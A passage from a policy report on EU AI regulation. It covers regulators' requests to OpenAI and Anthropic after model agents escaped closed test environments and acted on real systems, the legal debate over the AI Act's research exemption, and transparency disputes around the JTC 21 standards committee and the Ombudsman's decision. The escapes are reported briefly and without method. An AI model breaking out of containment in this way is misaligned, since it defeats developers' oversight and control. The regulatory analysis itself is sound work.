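Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. It then sent the companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Commissioner Virkkunen said that the first such requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

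### Does a research exemption cover the tests?

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to what happened, because both companies were only testing. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 confirms that this includes work aimed at a product as well as pure science. The European Commission also tells companies that research and development before release is not subject to the Act. On this view, the exclusion applies even when a test fails, and any damage has to be dealt with under other laws.

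The argument is weaker if the company had already released the model it was testing, because the exemption covers only the time before release. The exemption may end even earlier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reading some support, explaining that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff were using the model in their everyday work, the exemption might no longer have applied.

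Article 2(8) also does not protect "testing in real world conditions". The agents acted on real systems, but the companies had meant to keep them in closed environments. The Commission would have to argue that an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, which is a strained reading of the text.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development". If the Act ignored everything before release, that word would have little purpose. But the word could also mean that a company must account for risks from the development stage once it releases the model. On that reading, the Commission could ask whether the assessment of a released model had dealt properly with an earlier escape, but it could do little about a model that never reached the market.

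The code is clearer than the Act. Its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, "including during development that occurs before and after" its release. They also promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. These commitments seem to apply directly to a model that can break out of its test environment.

The Commission assured companies in 2025 that the code did not go beyond the scope of the Act. If the Act excludes the tests, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a promise about them. The assurance may have made the code easier to sign, but it makes the commitments on development harder to enforce. This problem comes from the exemption in the Act, which the chairs could not have removed, and not from lobbying over the code.

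The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which suggests that the Commission does not regard the exemption as decisive. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

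## Rules meant to balance and disclose participation

Critics of Europe's AI standards process have proposed remedies ranging from giving NGOs more money to taking the most sensitive drafting away from standards committees. The EU already pays for some participation. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office handles complaints about EU institutions, has inquired into whether JTC 21 should disclose who takes part and on whose behalf.

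### Grants for under-represented groups

The EU gives the four Annex III organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, according to the European Commission. The grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for SBS. If a full-time specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to follow AI, machinery and every other subject that affects workers.

In a June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation rules, the Commission found that funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and that they took part in more technical discussions. The grants probably helped, but the EU was also passing more laws that relied on standards, which gave the organisations more meetings to attend. Attendance is a weak measure of success, since nobody outside JTC 21 can identify a clause that any of the four changed.

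Grants to European organisations also do little to widen participation in the national committees, which decide how countries vote. According to the Commission, the four organisations see patchy participation at national level as an obstacle. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum, which is not one of the four, raised the same problem at a hearing in March 2026. He cited financial barriers for civil society and accessibility barriers for disabled people, according to highlights published by an EU advisory body (EESC, 2026). Funding NGOs to join national committees would address the problem more directly, because it could give them a say in a country's vote.

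The rules may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on which the grants are based, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Commission says the new regulation would widen participation for smaller firms. But SMEunited, which represents such firms, warned that it could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued in December with SMEunited and a builders' confederation, calls for stronger representation.

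### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory first sought information from the Commission, asking on 12 May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standard on risk management. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the Ombudsman. The Commission's digital department replied in late August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who employed the experts. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

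In its complaint, the Observatory argued that the Commission should introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, the panels that advise it on policy. It made four specific demands. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline.

| The Observatory's demand | The Commission's reply |
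|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | The internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
| Make consultants declare their interests and name their clients | No separate answer; rules for expert groups are unsuitable for standards |
| Publish minutes and working documents | Disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Improve the balance of interests | Already a priority, supported by grants and reporting duties |

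Anjinho responded on 30 April 2026 in the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee and tries to include more groups, but she still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations. She asked for a meeting before 16 June.

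### The decision of 25 November 2026

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration by the European Commission. According to her office's official case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to increase civil society participation.

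The European Ombudsman suggested that the Commission use the means at its disposal to encourage standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, according to the decision's summary, which describes her suggestions only in general terms. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

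The Observatory therefore lost its claim that the Commission had failed in its duties, but won some support for more openness. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, so their effect is uncertain. In April, Anjinho asked whether the Commission could "require" transparency, but in November she wanted the Commission to "encourage" it. She may have found no clear power to compel the standards bodies, though the summary does not explain the change in wording.

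The Commission has some leverage even without such a power. It writes the standardisation requests and could use a future one to ask CEN and CENELEC to publish their six-monthly reports on representation, along with a count of experts by employer. It could also attach conditions to the EU funding that the two organisations receive. Parliament and Council could go further and require disclosure in the new regulation.

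### What the Court opened to the public

The legal argument over secrecy depends on the *Public.Resource.Org* case (C-588/21 P). Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

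On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. EU law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The judges found such an interest, since harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and people must be able to read the law. They did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, so the ruling does not establish a right to republish one.

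The Commission must now give access to EN 18286 on request, because the Official Journal has cited it. But access at that stage comes too late for anyone who wants to influence a standard.

The Court did not rule on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as Anjinho pointed out in April. The Commission argues that these documents have no legal effects, so the judgment cannot establish an overriding public interest in releasing them. That is a fair reading of the case, but it does not rule out another public interest, such as knowing who shaped a rule that affects fundamental rights. The commercial argument against release is also weaker for these documents than for drafts. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and a buyer could use a late draft instead of paying for the standard, but could not use a list of the companies that attended that way.

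Winning this argument would not guarantee access, because the right covers only documents that the Commission holds. The Commission says that its digital department had no documents on JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when the Observatory asked. But it adds in the same reply that five officials in one of the department's units can log in to JTC 21's folders on the platform. The courts would have to decide whether the Commission "holds" a document that its officials can open on someone else's platform.

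### Naming employers and clients

A public list of JTC 21 experts' employers would settle the dispute over how many of them work for industry. It would also let other delegations check accusations like the one Gornet heard about seven objectors from the same company. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes, so an expert who notices several objectors from one company can hardly name it in public.

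The German lobby register offers some evidence that disclosure helps. Its dated entries let outsiders rule out a Google paper as the source of the phrase "reasonable efforts" in the code. Disclosure can therefore benefit companies too, when a suspicion about them is wrong.

According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told the Observatory that personal data protection and copyright prevented the minutes from being shared more widely. Privacy is a reasonable concern for individual experts, some of whom might face harassment. But CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone. A few national bodies already publish the members of their AI committees, and companies still take part in them.

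Disclosing consultants' clients matters more, because an employer's name reveals little when the employer is a consultancy. The EU's Transparency Register already expects lobbying consultancies to name the clients they represent before the EU institutions. Some consultants would object to a similar rule for standards work because their contracts are confidential, but the rule could cover only clients who pay for that work, so consultants would not have to name their other clients.

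These measures would mainly make it harder for national bodies to overlook that a single company's staff led several delegations. They would not change who votes or give an NGO the time to answer a company's comments.

### Publishing minutes and comments

Minutes would show who proposed a change and what reasons the group accepted. The code of practice is the best available test of this, because the chairs' notes on their drafts let outsiders say with some confidence that providers' complaints weakened the duty to publish model reports. Nobody can make a comparable finding about any JTC 21 clause.

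The code also shows the limits of openness, since publishing its drafts did not stop the chairs from weakening several safety rules. In the treaty talks, officials cited leaks of governments' positions as one reason for moving the drafting into a closed group. Publishing full minutes of standards meetings could similarly lead experts to bargain in private and use the meetings to confirm the result.

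JTC 21 could reduce that risk by publishing comments and the group's responses only after the formal vote. Outsiders could then check whether the editor had treated objections fairly, while experts could still change their minds without a public record of every step. The comments would come out too late to affect the standard, but in time for its revision and for any formal objection by Parliament or a member state.

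Most openness has been voluntary so far. CEN and CENELEC point to a public website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers at the time of the inquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November plenary, and it named civil society groups that took part. This information can help an NGO decide whether to join, but it does not record what each participant asked for.

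### Would conflict-of-interest rules exclude the experts?

The Commission's strongest objection concerns conflicts of interest. It told the Ombudsman that members of its expert groups must declare that they have none and report any that arise. It argued that if JTC 21 adopted that rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose "much needed technical industry expertise". The Commission added that the two kinds of group have different jobs, since expert groups help it prepare policy while standards bodies are private organisations.

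The objection is a sound argument against a ban. Companies whose products must meet a standard have an interest in it, as do many of the small firms that SBS represents. Excluding them all would leave the committee with few people who have built a high-risk system.

But the Observatory's four demands amount to disclosure and better balance, not a ban. Every company's experts could keep their seats, and consultants who named their clients could still draft standards. The Commission was answering a broader question from Anjinho about rules on composition, conflicts of interest and transparency. Even the rules for expert groups are less strict than the objection implies. The Commission's 2016 decision on these groups places the duty to declare conflicts on people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently. Companies and NGOs can join as organisations and openly represent their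 own interests.

A narrower rule could apply only to posts with control over the text. JTC 21 could, for instance, bar anyone who edited an international text from editing a European standard based on it. A Microsoft employee held both editing posts for quality management. Such a rule would leave that person's knowledge available to the group, but it could slow the work, because few people volunteer to edit and the committee is already late.

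Independent drafters would not end company influence either, since developers persuaded the code's independent chairs to relax some of its rules. Having independent chairs also does not guarantee that everyone else who handles the text is independent, as the complaint about the code's contractors illustrates.

### Should the Commission write some of the rules itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who heads Beyond Reach Consulting, want to divide the work. Their proposal, described in University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, has two tracks:

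- **Standards bodies** would keep standards whose main purpose is to make products work together or to provide minimum protection of health and safety.
- **The Commission** would preside over common specifications where a product affects many groups in different settings, and where their interests conflict with the provider's or protecting them attracts significant political debate.

Yeung and Shaw think the current system works well for the first kind of standard. They argue that, for the second kind, well-resourced companies can shape the text to suit themselves and the public has too little chance to take part. They consider the high-risk AI standards a good example.

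Article 41 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, already allows common specifications, but only as a fallback. The Commission may adopt them if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, deliver it late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Yeung and Shaw would make common specifications the normal route for contested subjects, which would probably require changing the law.

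The Commission prefers to keep common specifications as a fallback. It told Anjinho that it had no plans for any on AI and would reconsider only if finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission's October proposal would clarify their use but still treats them as a back-up for when standards are not ready.

Sorting standards into tracks would be difficult. A test of whether a recruitment tool gives stable results looks technical, but the choice of applicants to test it on affects whose rejections get noticed. If the Commission handled only the choice of applicants, two bodies would have to write rules for the same test. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria and procedures.

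Any estimate of the staff and time needed is therefore rough. In February 2025 the Commission needed about a dozen officials just to review JTC 21's drafts. Writing them would take more people, and the Commission would have to pay for work that companies, universities and NGOs now largely fund themselves. The code took a little over nine months from its opening meeting to publication. At that pace, common specifications begun in January 2027 would be ready in October, less than two months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start. That is optimistic, because the high-risk standards cover ten areas, the Commission would need member states' backing to adopt the specifications, and Yeung and Shaw want more public deliberation than the code had.

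Companies would also get involved if the Commission did the drafting, as they did with the code. The second track has the advantage of being more accountable, because Parliament can question a commissioner about a specification but has no such power over a standards committee.

Civil society groups disagree about how much to change the standard-setting system. The European Disability Forum wants an accountable body with balanced representation to write all standards that the Commission requests, including those on ordinary product safety. ANEC prefers to strengthen the present system. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* calls for a permanent multidisciplinary team within the Commission to replace the outside consultants who assess finished standards. The Commission already does this work in-house for AI. ANEC's plan would cost much less than a second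 track for writing standards and could start sooner, but a team that only assesses standards cannot rewrite the weak clauses it rejects.
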